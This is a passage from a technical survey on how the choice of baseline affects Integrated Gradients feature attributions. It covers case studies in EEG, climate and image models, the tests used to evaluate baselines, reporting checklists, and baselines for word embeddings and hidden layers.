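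On photographs, a zero baseline and a blurred one can also give substantially different pixel rankings. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that a quality score for IG rose from 0.156 to 0.304 on 500 ImageNet images when a blurred baseline replaced the zero one.

### EEG channels

*Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, a study of depression detection, found much more stable rankings. It used 19-electrode recordings from 70 patients and 70 healthy people, cut into two-second segments. Five networks, one for each cross-validation fold, classified the participants with an average accuracy of 91%. The study computed IG in 100 steps from two baselines, zeros and Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of the training data. It then compared the channel rankings by Kendall's $\tau$ and by the Jaccard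 index for the top one, three and five channels.

The paper describes $\tau$ as "consistently high across folds" and the Jaccard scores as varying little, but gives the values only in a chart. Its results section also gives a different description of the two baselines, as subject-specific and zero, so it is unclear which comparison the chart shows.

If the study compared zeros with noise, the linear formula predicts close agreement. The study standardised every channel before training, so zero is the channel's mean and the noise varies around it. In a linear model, averaging attributions over many noise baselines would give the same result as using a zero baseline. The study also averaged absolute attributions before ranking, which removes most disagreement about single segments. Its result supports the ranking of channels across the whole group, but gives little evidence about whether one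 patient's explanation would change with the baseline.

The same study compared IG with other attribution methods. The channel rankings from IG and Grad-CAM, a method based on the network's last convolutional layer, had a $\tau$ of 0.93, so about 6 of the 171 channel pairs were in a different order. DeepSHAP agreed much less with the other methods, with $\tau$ values of 0.36 to 0.44, or 48 to 55 pairs in a different order. The study attributes this to the methods' different assumptions, but DeepSHAP also used a different baseline, 40 random training segments, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

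Mamalakis and colleagues warn about this problem and advise using the same baseline for every method in a comparison. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* found in simulations that different baselines were the main cause of disagreement between methods. The simulations used simple synthetic tabular data without correlated features or interactions, so the methods themselves may contribute more to the disagreement in realistic models.

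### Climate and weather

Mamalakis and colleagues changed the baseline for a single prediction and examined the resulting attribution maps. Their network takes a map of annual temperatures at 10,512 grid points and estimates the global mean temperature without that year's natural fluctuations. They trained it on 70 climate simulations covering 1850 to 2100, and its average error on ten others was 0.068 °C. For the simulated 2022 map they examined, it predicted 15.4 °C.

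| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Total to divide | Regions with the largest attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | Between 55°S and 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

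The linear formula helps to explain the first two rows. The tropics are far above 0 °C, so they get large attributions with a zero baseline. They are much closer to their own 19th-century temperatures, so most of that attribution disappears when those temperatures are the baseline. The weights also matter. The high latitudes have warmed a great deal since 1850–1880 but get little attribution. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect this is because temperatures there fluctuate too much to be a reliable guide to global warming.

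The early and late averages highlight nearly the same regions with opposite signs. Ranking features by absolute value would therefore give nearly the same order for both, while ranking them by signed value would nearly reverse the order.

Mamalakis and colleagues compared the maps by eye and did not calculate rank correlations. They explained only one prediction by one network, so the study shows that large changes can happen but not how often. In this nearly linear task, IG and DeepSHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they shared a baseline, so the choice of baseline mattered far more than the choice of method.

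*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* measured agreement numerically on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that describe a simple chaotic flow. A network learned to predict the variables $x$, $y$ and $z$ a short time ahead, with an $R^2$ of 0.9999. Because the equations are known, the study could also apply the formulas for gradient × input and IG directly to them, which gave a reference for each type of method. Gradient × input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) have a built-in baseline of zero, a state that the system never visits. IG and Shapley values used the mean state as their baseline.

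The study scored the methods at 500 points against both references:

| Measure | Against the method's own reference | Against the other reference |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attributions with the same sign | 0.90–1.00 | 0.65–0.76 |
| Correlation of absolute sizes | 0.86–0.99 | 0.19–0.33 |

The correlations against the method's own reference exclude an LRP variant that passes on only positive contributions. The two groups seem to agree fairly well on the signs of their attributions, but the sizes have little in common. This is partly due to the baseline, but also because the gradient in a chaotic system changes quickly from place to place and only IG averages it along a path.

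### When to expect large changes

The most useful warning sign that two baselines will rank features differently is the distance between them, measured for each feature in standard deviations and multiplied by how strongly the model responds to that feature. The black image, which was far from the data in many pixels, changed even the averaged ranking, while switching between the two EEG baselines, which had the same mean, changed the averaged EEG ranking little. A raw zero baseline is especially risky for features whose values are far from zero, such as temperature or year of construction.

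Rankings also change easily when many features have similar attributions. Neighbouring pixels often carry nearly the same information, which may be why the top-ranked pixel changed about twice as often as the top-ranked house feature.

Curvature and interactions matter most when choosing between the mean input and an average over many baselines. The gap between the model's output at the mean input and its average output is a first indication of how much the attributions will differ, but a small gap does not guarantee that they will be similar. For the housing model, the two outputs were 11.948 and 11.989 on the logarithmic scale, a difference of about 4% in price.

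Strongly correlated features also make rankings unstable, at least for methods that fill in missing values from the data. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) explained random forests by replacing features with values drawn either from all rows or only from similar ones. On California housing data, the two resulting rankings had a $\tau$ of only 0.47 to 0.58, so 21% to 27% of the pairs swapped. On insurance data, $\tau$ was 0.80 to 0.82. Correlated features such as latitude and longitude changed the most. Random forests have no useful gradients, so these numbers do not carry over directly to IG, but IG has a related weakness. Sarpong and Commey illustrate that a straight line from a zero baseline can begin well outside the data, where training does not constrain the gradients. When two features always move together, changing one without the other quickly produces inputs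 outside the data.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested twelve baselines on several image classifiers and found that their effects on stability varied by classifier, with no general pattern. Two baselines that give similar results on one network may therefore not do so on another, so the comparison is worth repeating when the network changes.

Feature rankings computed from a mean baseline are least stable for ordinary inputs. If all of a patient's features are close to their means, the attributions are small and so are the gaps between them, so a slight change in the reference population can change the ranking. For a patient with one extreme value, the same feature would probably stay at the top after such a change.

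## Testing whether one baseline is better than another

When two baselines rank different features first, a user wants to know which ranking is better. Nobody knows the correct attributions for a real network, so the available tests measure something related, such as how far the output falls when the top-ranked features are removed. Many of these tests can expose a bad attribution, but they are much worse at showing which of two baselines is better, often because the test itself requires a baseline.

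### Ablating the top-ranked features

The usual starting point is an ablation test. It removes the features that an attribution ranks highest and measures the effect on the output. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used this test to compare baselines on the image classifier Inception V4:

1. Take 1,000 images that the network classifies correctly, and compute attributions from each baseline, with 500 samples per image.
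2. Rank the pixels of each image by attribution.
3. Replace the top-ranked pixels, either with a mean value or with their values in a blurred copy of the image.
4. Record the score for the correct class as a fraction of its original value, and repeat with more pixels.

The faster the score falls, the better the baseline does. A random ranking of the pixels serves as a control.

Baselines drawn from the training data or from uniform noise did better than most others, whatever the test replaced pixels with. The blurred baseline also did well, and it matched these two when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones.

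Neighbouring pixels reveal much of what a removed pixel contained, so the Distill article also tried removing a whole region. It computed the centre of mass of each attribution map and replaced a box around that point. All baselines scored about the same, and only slightly better than random noise. The article suggests this is because the main object is usually in the middle of a photograph. The centre of mass of a noise map is also in the middle, typically within a pixel of it for an image 299 pixels wide, so the control removes the object too. The test also reduces each map to a single point, which discards nearly everything that distinguishes one baseline from another.

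### The replacement value is also a baseline

Removing a feature from an input means giving it some other value. That value is a baseline, and the test favours attributions measured from it. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, replacing a set $S$ of features with the values $r_i$ lowers the output by

$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i (x_i - r_i).$$

Each term is the attribution that integrated gradients (IG) gives feature $i$ from the baseline $r$. Removing the top $k$ features by these attributions therefore produces the largest possible drop for every $k$, so no other baseline can do better than $r$ on a test that replaces removed features with their values in $r$.

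The weather model $\theta + 0.6h$, where $\theta$ is temperature and $h$ is humidity, shows the effect. At 10 °C and 40% humidity, its score is 34. When the features are ranked by signed attribution, humidity comes first with a baseline of zero, and temperature comes first with a baseline of the training means, 12 °C and 50%. The table gives the score after removing one feature.

| Feature removed | Replaced with 0 | Replaced with its mean |
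|---|---|---|
| Humidity (first from the zero baseline) | 10 | 40 |
| Temperature (first from the mean baseline) | 24 | 36 |

A lower score is better, so each baseline scores best on the test that uses its own values. When the temperature is converted to Fahrenheit, the zero baseline ranks temperature first. Replacing the temperature with 0 °F lowers the score to 6.2, while replacing humidity with 0 still gives 10, so the zero baseline again scores best, now with the opposite ranking. An ablation test that replaces features with zeros therefore doesn't reveal that a zero baseline's ranking depends on the units.

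The same reasoning may explain part of the Distill result. In a linear model, baselines drawn from the training data act like the mean image, and baselines drawn from uniform noise act like a mid-grey image. The mean of many photographs is fairly close to mid-grey, so both baselines should do well when the test replaces pixels with a mean. Deep networks are not linear, so this explanation is only partial, but it weakens the result as evidence for either baseline. The article also raises the question of whether uniform noise would do even better if the test replaced pixels with uniform noise.

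Tan proposed the maximum-entropy baseline together with an ablation test that uses it as the replacement, which gives the new baseline an advantage. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that the ranking of attribution methods on the standard removal tests is also highly sensitive to the replacement.

The dependence is arguably harmless when ablation is used to compare two methods with the same baseline, because someone who wants to know how an input differs from the average should test with the average. This reasoning doesn't help a user who is still deciding which comparison to make. That user can run every baseline against every replacement and give little weight to the cases where the two match. If a baseline also does well with other replacements, then at least its success isn't due only to the match.

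### Ablation on tables of data

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, used ablation tests to compare six baselines under four attribution methods (IG, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP). They replaced the top-ranked features with random noise and measured the drop in F1, a score that combines a classifier's precision and recall. The tests used five tabular datasets with between 11 and 561 features, including data from spam emails, card fraud and movement sensors.

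No baseline was best in every case. Averaged over the datasets, a constant, a blurred input, Gaussian noise around the input and a sample of training rows all did well. Uniform noise and the maximum-distance baseline often did little or no better than a random baseline. All baselines did equally well on the fraud data, but Haug and colleagues advise caution about that result because 99.8% of the cases belonged to one class.

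The poor score for uniform noise contradicts the Distill study. Haug and colleagues suggest that uniform values may be unrealistic for tabular data. A related explanation is that, in the linear formula, uniform noise acts like a baseline in the middle of each feature's range. The middle is near the mean for pixels but can be far from it for a skewed feature. If most card payments are around \$100 and the largest is \$10,000, the middle of the range is about \$5,000.

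Haug and colleagues standardised the continuous features, so zero was the mean of each. The constant baseline's good score is therefore not evidence for using zeros on unstandardised features. If their replacement noise was also centred on zero, the test favoured this baseline.

Their blurred baseline did almost exactly as well as the constant, which is also unsurprising. The columns of a table have no natural order, so they shuffled the features 1,000 times, blurred each version and averaged the results. This mixes each value with the average of all the other features in the row. When that average is close to zero, the difference between $x_i$ and its baseline is nearly a fixed fraction of $x_i$, so in a linear model the features have the same attribution ranking as with a zero baseline.

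Haug and colleagues suggest that baselines work better the more closely they follow the data distribution. Their results with training rows as baselines fit this idea, but the Gaussian baseline also scored well, even though it is centred on the input, not the data. In a nearly linear model, the Gaussian baseline's attributions are only sampling noise that grows with the gradient, so its good score may reflect the model's sensitivity to each feature more than what the baseline represents.

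### Insertion minus deletion

Insertion tests reverse ablation by adding the top-ranked pixels back to a blank or blurred image. A deletion test removes them in the same order. The score for each test is the area under the curve of the model's confidence, and DiffID is the insertion area minus the deletion area.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* reports DiffID scores, where higher is better, for three methods with three baselines on 500 ImageNet images and ResNet18. The methods are plain IG, Guided IG, which at each step changes the pixels with the smallest gradients, and the paper's own Spectral IG, which adds the image's coarse structure before its fine detail.

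| Method | Zero | Mean | Blurred | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

IG scores best with the blurred image, Guided IG with the mean and Spectral IG with zero. Spectral IG scores highest of the three methods with the zero and blurred baselines, but Guided IG scores highest with the mean. Its lead there is only 0.007, which could be chance with 500 images. The baseline has a much larger effect than this on plain IG. Replacing zero with a blurred image brings its score from less than half of Spectral IG's to within 0.01 of it.

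The paper says that subtracting the two areas cancels biases that come from modifying images. It does not cancel the advantage of a matching baseline. In a linear model, let $A_k$ be the sum of $w_i(x_i - r_i)$ over the top $k$ pixels. After $k$ steps, the insertion output is $f(r) + A_k$ and the deletion output is $f(x) - A_k$, so the difference is

$$2A_k - \big(f(x) - f(r)\big).$$

The term in brackets is the same for every ranking, so the baseline $r$ still gives the best ranking. How well mean or blurred baselines compare with others in the table depends on what the test puts in place of a missing pixel.

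Spectral IG's small range shows that its score changes little with the baseline. Its attributions could still change, since two different rankings can have similar scores.

The scores may also disagree with each other. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* used a deletion score and two others, labelled ISC and AIC, to compare twelve baselines on the image classifier EVA-02. An image of all ones did best on deletion, uniform noise did best on ISC, and an image with its windows shuffled did best on AIC but came last on the other two.

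*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives a general cause for such disagreement. It describes a faithfulness criterion as three choices: which comparisons to make, how to assess each one, and how to combine the results. It shows that criteria with different choices can rank explanations in different orders. Reporting only the score on which the chosen baseline did best therefore gives readers very little information.

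### Inputs unlike the training data

A photograph with a tenth of its pixels replaced by grey looks unlike anything in the training set. Sundararajan and colleagues objected in 2017 that the score may drop because the network has never seen such an image, whether or not the removed pixels mattered.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included random rankings in an ablation test that replaced pixels with zeros or noise. It concludes that the unnatural look of isolated pixels contributes to the drop, along with the loss of information. A scattered ranking can therefore score better than it should. This also matters when comparing baselines, because some produce more scattered maps than others.

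Anyone who rejects ablation for this reason should also worry about IG itself, because the images along its path are generally unrealistic too.

#### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced remove-and-retrain (ROAR) to deal with unfamiliar inputs:

1. Compute attributions for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels in each image with an uninformative value.
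3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

The new network was trained on altered images, so a loss of accuracy is more likely to mean that the pixels contained useful information. Accuracy fell modestly with retraining and far more without it.

Retraining takes a lot of compute. The benchmark trained five networks for each method and each share of pixels, so comparing six baselines at five shares in the same way would take 150 training runs.

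Correlated features cause a more basic problem. The Distill article gives the example of a model that uses only the first of two features containing nearly the same information. An accurate attribution gives all the credit to that first feature. But retraining without it produces a model that uses the second feature and does just as well, so the accurate attribution appears to have failed. ROAR measures which features contain information about the class, whereas a baseline is supposed to help explain how one particular model used them.

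This problem occurs throughout an image because neighbouring pixels are similar. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), accuracy on CIFAR-10's small photographs did not fall until 70% of the pixels ranked highest by IG were removed. IG may have picked unimportant pixels, or the network may have guessed the missing pixels from their neighbours, since IG's maps tend to be speckled. In the same paper, smoothing another method's maps raised its score to match the best methods.

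In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found on three image datasets that blurrier maps tend to get better ROAR scores. Smoothing a map without looking at the model or the data often improves its score, even though it can't add information about the model. A baseline that gives smoother maps can therefore score better for a reason unrelated to the model.

The removed pixels also leave a visible shape. If they outline a bird, a retrained network can recognise the bird from the hole, and a good attribution then gets a bad score. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found that this leakage strongly affects the results. Their alternative, ROAD, reduces the leakage and needs no retraining, which cuts computation by up to 99%. But Song and colleagues found the same preference for blurry maps in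 ROAD.

Shih and colleagues used retraining to compare baselines. They removed the pixels that distinguished one class from another according to each attribution, then trained classifiers on those pairs of classes. Their generated baselines and the nearest training example of the other class both beat zero and expected gradients (EG). This result supports using such baselines to explain why a picture shows an apple and not an orange, but it is much weaker evidence about other questions, since zero and EG do not single out the other class for comparison.

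### Tests with known answers

A developer can avoid some of these problems by building a test case with a known answer. The Distill article does this with digits that have a class-coded patch in the corner. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar procedure for text: add a word that reveals the label, confirm that the trained model relies on it, and check whether the attribution ranks it near the top. The confirmation is essential because the model might ignore the added word.

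Such a test can show that a baseline hides a feature the model uses, but it should cover every class. A black baseline misses the patch on a 0, where the patch is black, and a white baseline misses it on a 9, where the patch is white. Both baselines could pass a test on the digit 5 alone. A baseline that finds the patch may still be a poor choice for other features, so the planted feature should resemble the kind of shortcut the user is worried about.

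Synthetic functions have exact attribution formulas, which can reveal errors in the code but can't show which baseline to use. For $f = 2x_1 + x_2$, the exact attributions are $2(x_1 - b_1)$ and $x_2 - b_2$, whatever the baseline $b$.

A benchmark can supply its own ranking of the features, such as the sizes of the coefficients, but the choice of data then affects the comparison. The ROAR benchmark was checked on artificial data drawn from standard normal distributions, by comparing the true ranking with a random and an inverted one. On data like these, the zero vector and the mean are the same baseline, so a comparison between them would be a tie. With the function above, both give mean absolute attributions of about 1.6 for $x_1$ and 0.8 for $x_2$. If 10 is added to every value of $x_2$ and the model is adjusted so that its predictions stay the same, the mean baseline gives the same attributions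 as before, while the zero baseline gives 1.6 and 10. The input-shift test described earlier applies the same idea to a real network.

Human-drawn boxes around objects are a weaker kind of answer because they show where a person would look. In the 2017 paper on IG, a picture of a butterfly also had attribution on the leaf beneath it, where the network may well have found evidence. Scores based on these boxes may also not separate the baselines much. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, constant baselines scored within 8.4% of each other on two measures of overlap with the object.

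### Random weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks that don't require removing anything. One replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels. In both cases the attributions should change. If they don't, they probably depend on the image more than on what the model has learned. Sarpong and Commey list IG as passing both checks, which they call necessary but not sufficient.

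Passing the weight-randomization test is weak evidence that a baseline is good. IG multiplies the average gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, and for a fixed baseline, randomizing the weights changes only the gradient. With a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero attribution whether or not the weights are randomized. On handwritten digits, the maps from the trained and randomized networks therefore agree across most of the background, and the outline of the digit may remain visible in both. A random-noise baseline doesn't produce these zeros, so it could look more sensitive to the weights without being a better comparison for a digit.

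Failing the check doesn't prove that a baseline is bad either. The Distill article created a version of the digits with noise scattered across each image, and the brightness of the noise encoded the class. A network trained on these images reached over 99% accuracy, but its EG maps looked just like those of a network with random weights, because the trained network used features spread all over the image. This case was constructed on purpose, so the check is still worth running on ordinary data. But a user who finds similar maps should look for other explanations before blaming the baseline.

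### Attribution error

Cui and Fan would replace most of these tests with a single number, the attribution error, which is the completeness gap described earlier. They object to ablation because it ignores how features work together. For example, a child needs both parents, so removing one parent at a time would give each of them all the credit. They also object to judging attributions by human expectations, since the model may have learned something other than what people expect.

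They tested the proposal on 1,194 images with the object detector DETR. For class probabilities, the average error was 0.98 for ODAM, a method that uses a single gradient. For IG, it was 0.27 when attributing the output to features from an early part of the network and 0.03 with features closer to the output. They acknowledge that ODAM and IG have different baselines, so the comparison is not strictly fair.

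Like any completeness check, this tests the integration and not the baseline, which Cui and Fan themselves write "can be chosen arbitrarily". If one baseline has a larger error than another, it needs more integration steps, which takes more computation but doesn't make the comparison less appropriate. Even a useless attribution can have zero error, such as one that assigns all of $f(x) - f(x')$ to the top left pixel.

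### What to report about a baseline

Since no score settles which baseline is better, readers need to know which one a study used. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a failure only if researchers don't state which baseline they used, or if they present the attributions as the only correct ones. In their survey, they propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions, but they don't present it as an accepted standard.

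The third item concerns the baseline. For a single baseline, it asks what the baseline was, such as zero, the mean or a blurred image. For a distribution, it asks where the baselines came from and how many the study used. Several other items are needed to interpret that information:

- which output the attributions explain, for example a probability or the score before the softmax
- what counts as a feature, and whether the results are signed, absolute, clipped or smoothed
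- the path and the number of steps, with random seeds and an estimate of the error for sampled methods
- the results of a random-weight or shuffled-label check, and of at least one ablation-type test and one stability test

Their short example for an image classifier specifies a blurred baseline with a blur width of 30 pixels, 200 steps, and an integration error below 1% compared with a 2,000-step calculation. It also reports an insertion score of 0.74 but doesn't specify the starting image. If that image was also blurred, the test favoured the blurred baseline. A report should therefore give the replacement value alongside any such score.

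The checklist also omits the preprocessing, which determines what "zero" means, and the model's output at the baseline. Both are worth including. If the baseline is a mean, the report should also name the population it was averaged over.

A report can also state whether another reasonable baseline would change the conclusion. For the weather model, a complete statement could read: "We computed IG from the training means of 12 °C and 50% humidity, where the score is 42. Temperature ranks first by signed value from this baseline, but humidity ranks first from a baseline of 0 °C and 0% humidity."

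## Baselines for word embeddings and hidden activations

Text enters a language model as vectors, so a gradient-based explanation of which words mattered has to go through those vectors. People who study how a model works also want to know which internal parts produced a result. Both uses require a baseline for values that, unlike temperatures in °C, have no unit or chosen origin, because training sets them and only later layers use them.

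### Shifts that the next layer absorbs

Suppose a layer produces the hidden vector $h$ and the next layer computes $Wh + b$. We can add a constant vector $c$ to $h$ by changing the first layer's biases, and cancel it in the second layer:

$$W(h + c) + (b - Wc) = Wh + b.$$

The algebra is the same as for the shifted digits, but here the shift happens inside the network. The network remains the same function of its input, so attributions to the input don't change, but attributions to $h$ from a zero baseline do. For example, if $y = 3h_1 + 2h_2$ and $h = (2, 1)$, then $y = 8$ and the attributions are 6 and 2. If we lower every value of $h_1$ by 3 and add 9 to the bias, $y$ is still 8, but the attributions become −3 and 2, so the second unit now has the higher signed value.

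The mean of $h$ over the data moves with the shift, so a mean baseline gives the same attributions in both networks. Training could have produced either network, and the data don't determine which one has the right origin for a zero baseline.

### What ReLUs and normalisation rule out

The algebra requires a bias that can add $c$, and a ReLU layer has none after the nonlinearity. Changing the bias before the ReLU changes which inputs switch the unit off, and the next layer can't generally undo that. Multiplying a ReLU unit's output by a positive number is still possible, but it leaves zero unchanged. An output of zero therefore always means that the unit is off. Zero may still be a strange baseline for a unit that is on for nearly every input.

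Normalisation layers restrict shifts in a different way. The formula for RMSNorm, which Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give for the language models they study, divides a vector by its root mean square:

$$\frac{\gamma_i\,x_i}{\sqrt{\epsilon + \overline{x^2}}},$$

where $\gamma_i$ is a learned scale and $\epsilon$ a tiny constant. Adding $c$ to $x$ changes the denominator by an amount that depends on the input, so no fixed bias can cancel it. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates. It therefore removes a shift that is equal in all coordinates, but other shifts generally change its output.

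Normalisation layers fix the origin of a sum but not the origins of its terms. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, attention heads move information between words, and blocks called MLPs process each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream. If one head adds $c$ at every position and a bias in the same layer subtracts it, the total passed to the normalisation is unchanged. GPT-2 has biases that allow this exact cancellation. A zero baseline for the head's output would still count $c$ as part of the head's contribution.

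RMSNorm also makes zero an awkward baseline for integrated gradients (IG). On the line from 0 to $x$, the normalised vector barely changes once $\alpha$ is well above $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. If $x$ has a root mean square of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, the normalised vector reaches 99.5% of its final size by $\alpha = 0.01$. For an output that is linear in this vector, a sum over 100 evenly spaced points recovers only about 1.2% of the change, because almost all of the change happens before the first point. A completeness check would reveal this error. In a full model, position vectors added to the input can soften the jump near zero.

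### Word embeddings

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's vector in an embedding table. IG gives an attribution to each coordinate of the vector, and users add these up to get one number per token. Rotating the embedding space does not change this sum, as shown earlier for mixtures within a group, so the main concern is the choice of baseline.

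Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a vector of zeros as the baseline for word embeddings. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. They concede that the zero vector isn't a valid input to a text network.

Their argument describes how training tends to place unimportant words near the origin, but the network's function doesn't require them to be there. Models such as BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector to each embedding. Adding $c$ to every token's embedding and subtracting it from every position vector leaves all the sums unchanged, but the unimportant words now lie near $c$. Embeddings usually start out near zero, which gives some reason to treat the origin as special. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) found no pattern in its IG attributions and suggests that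 the zero baseline was the cause.

The padding token, which fills up short texts, is another candidate. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues against it because its embedding is untrained and could lie close to a word with a specific meaning. The paper prefers the mask token, which some models learn to treat as a missing word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also prefers the mask token, but on the suspicion that training does update the padding embedding. Whether it does depends on the model and the software, so users have to check.

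The same paper measured the model's output on sequences made only of one token, since a baseline should score near zero:

| Token repeated | Length 1 | Length 10 | Length 25 | Length 50 | Length 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Padding | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

The mask does better for ten or more tokens, but the two are almost equal for a single token. A near-zero score also determines only the total of the attributions, as the product example showed, so this is modest evidence for the mask.

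The average embedding transforms with the embedding table, so it is equivariant. The mask and padding embeddings are also equivariant if the user reads them from the table. However, an average over the vocabulary gives a very rare token the same weight as "the", and the result does not correspond to any token. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) defines zero, mask, padding and average baselines for the language model RoBERTa. All four leave the start, end and padding tokens at their own values, so these tokens get an attribution of zero. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) lists the token for unknown words as another option.

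Models that predict the next word usually have no mask token. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, they have also never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. Even when a model has a mask token, the points halfway between the mask's embedding and a word's embedding don't correspond to tokens.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* changes the question as well as the baseline. For each word, it replaces only that word with the mask and holds the others fixed. By completeness, the word's total is then the drop in output from masking it:

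$$\sum_j \mathrm{IG}_{ij} = f(x) - f(x \text{ with word } i \text{ masked}).$$

One extra run of the model per word gives the same number without gradients, up to numerical error and rescaling. These totals don't generally add up to the effect of masking the whole sentence, because either of two words can be enough for a prediction on its own.

### Apollo Research's argument for integrated gradients between layers

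Inside the network, attribution measures how strongly a feature in one layer influences a feature in a later one. *Interpretability*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues for IG as the measure. It adds consistency under coordinate transformations to the four properties, including completeness, behind the 2017 argument for path methods. It does so because a hidden layer's activations form a vector that can be described in any set of axes, so structure that matters for the computation shouldn't depend on the axes.

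The new axiom applies to one particular set of axes, rotated so that the first points along $\delta = h - h'$, the activation minus the baseline. All other coordinates then equal their baseline values, so the first must receive all of the attribution and the others none. IG satisfies this because each of its attributions contains the factor $\delta_i$. The axiom does not require attributions to stay the same under every rotation, a condition IG would fail because its attributions changed from $(1, 0)$ to $(1/2, 1/2)$ in the earlier example.

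#### Why only the straight path passes

The proof sketch considers averages of monotone paths from baseline to activation. Write $u_1$ for the coordinate along $\delta$ and $u_2, u_3, \dots$ for the perpendicular ones. Apart from a constant and the scale of $u_1$, Apollo Research's test function is

$$g(u) = u_1\,e^{-\kappa(u_2^2 + u_3^2 + \cdots)}, \qquad \kappa > 0 .$$

It grows along the activation's own direction and shrinks when a path strays from it. Integrating by parts gives the total attribution to the perpendicular directions:

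$$\int \left(1 - e^{-\kappa(u_2^2 + u_3^2 + \cdots)}\right) du_1 .$$

A path that is monotone in the original coordinates never moves backwards along $u_1$. The integral is therefore zero if the path stays on the straight line and positive otherwise. Positive integrals can't cancel in an average over several paths, so every path in the average has to be straight.

A polynomial makes the effect easy to calculate. Let

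$$f(z_1, z_2) = (z_1 + z_2)\left(1 - \tfrac12(z_1 - z_2)^2\right),$$

with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an activation of $(1, 1)$, where the output is 2. The straight path gives all of the 2 to the diagonal direction. A path that changes $z_1$ first and $z_2$ second gives 1/3 to the perpendicular direction, although the activation has no component there. So does the path in the opposite order, and therefore also their average.

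The argument has two gaps. First, it relies on a published claim that only averages of monotone path methods satisfy the first four axioms, which Lundstrom and colleagues showed to be false without an extra condition. Second, it assumes that rotating the axes only relabels the points of a path. If we instead recomputed the Shapley–Shubik method in the rotated coordinates, only $u_1$ would change, so $u_1$ would receive all the attribution and the method would satisfy the axiom. The axiom therefore singles out IG only if the path must be the same curve in every coordinate system. That requirement seems reasonable for hidden layers, where the axes are often arbitrary, but it is stronger than the axiom as stated.

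The more basic limitation, which neither gap affects, is that $\delta$ depends on the baseline. For $h = (2, 1)$, all the attribution should go to the direction $(2, 1)$ if the baseline is $(0, 0)$, but to $(0, 1)$ if the baseline is $(2, 0)$. The axiom covers rotations but not shifts. Apollo Research acknowledges that they don't yet have "a good framing for picking the baseline in a principled way".

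#### Mean baselines don't match across layers

Apollo Research considers zero and the mean as baselines. With a zero baseline, it is unclear whether biases folded into the activations should also be zero. Zero baselines are also inconsistent across layers for some nonlinearities. For example, the sigmoid function maps 0 to 0.5, so zeros in one layer don't produce zeros in the next.

The mean has the same problem with ReLUs. Let $a$ be a standard normal activation and $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(a)$ the next one. The mean of $a$ is 0, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(0) = 0$. But the mean of $r$ is

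$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(a)] = \int_0^\infty a\,\frac{e^{-a^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,da = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.40 .$$

Each layer's attributions are complete with respect to its own baseline, but they explain different amounts:

| Activation $a$ | Change in $r$ explained by $a$ | Change in $r$ from its own mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.40 |

At $a = -1$, the inactive unit is 0.40 below the baseline used for the later layer, but there is no change to attribute in the earlier layer. Tracing an output back through both layers therefore leaves a difference of 0.40 unexplained.

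One way to restore consistency is to choose a baseline input and run it through the network, as DeepLIFT does. Each layer's baseline then follows from the previous one, although the later baselines are no longer means. Another is to average over real inputs, as expected gradients does. Each real input supplies a matching pair $(a', \mathrm{ReLU}(a'))$, and the attribution to $a$ averages to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(a) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a')\big] = r - 0.40,$$

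which is 0.60 or −0.40 in the two rows of the table. This removes the mismatch at the price of many more gradients, and it still leaves open which inputs to average over.

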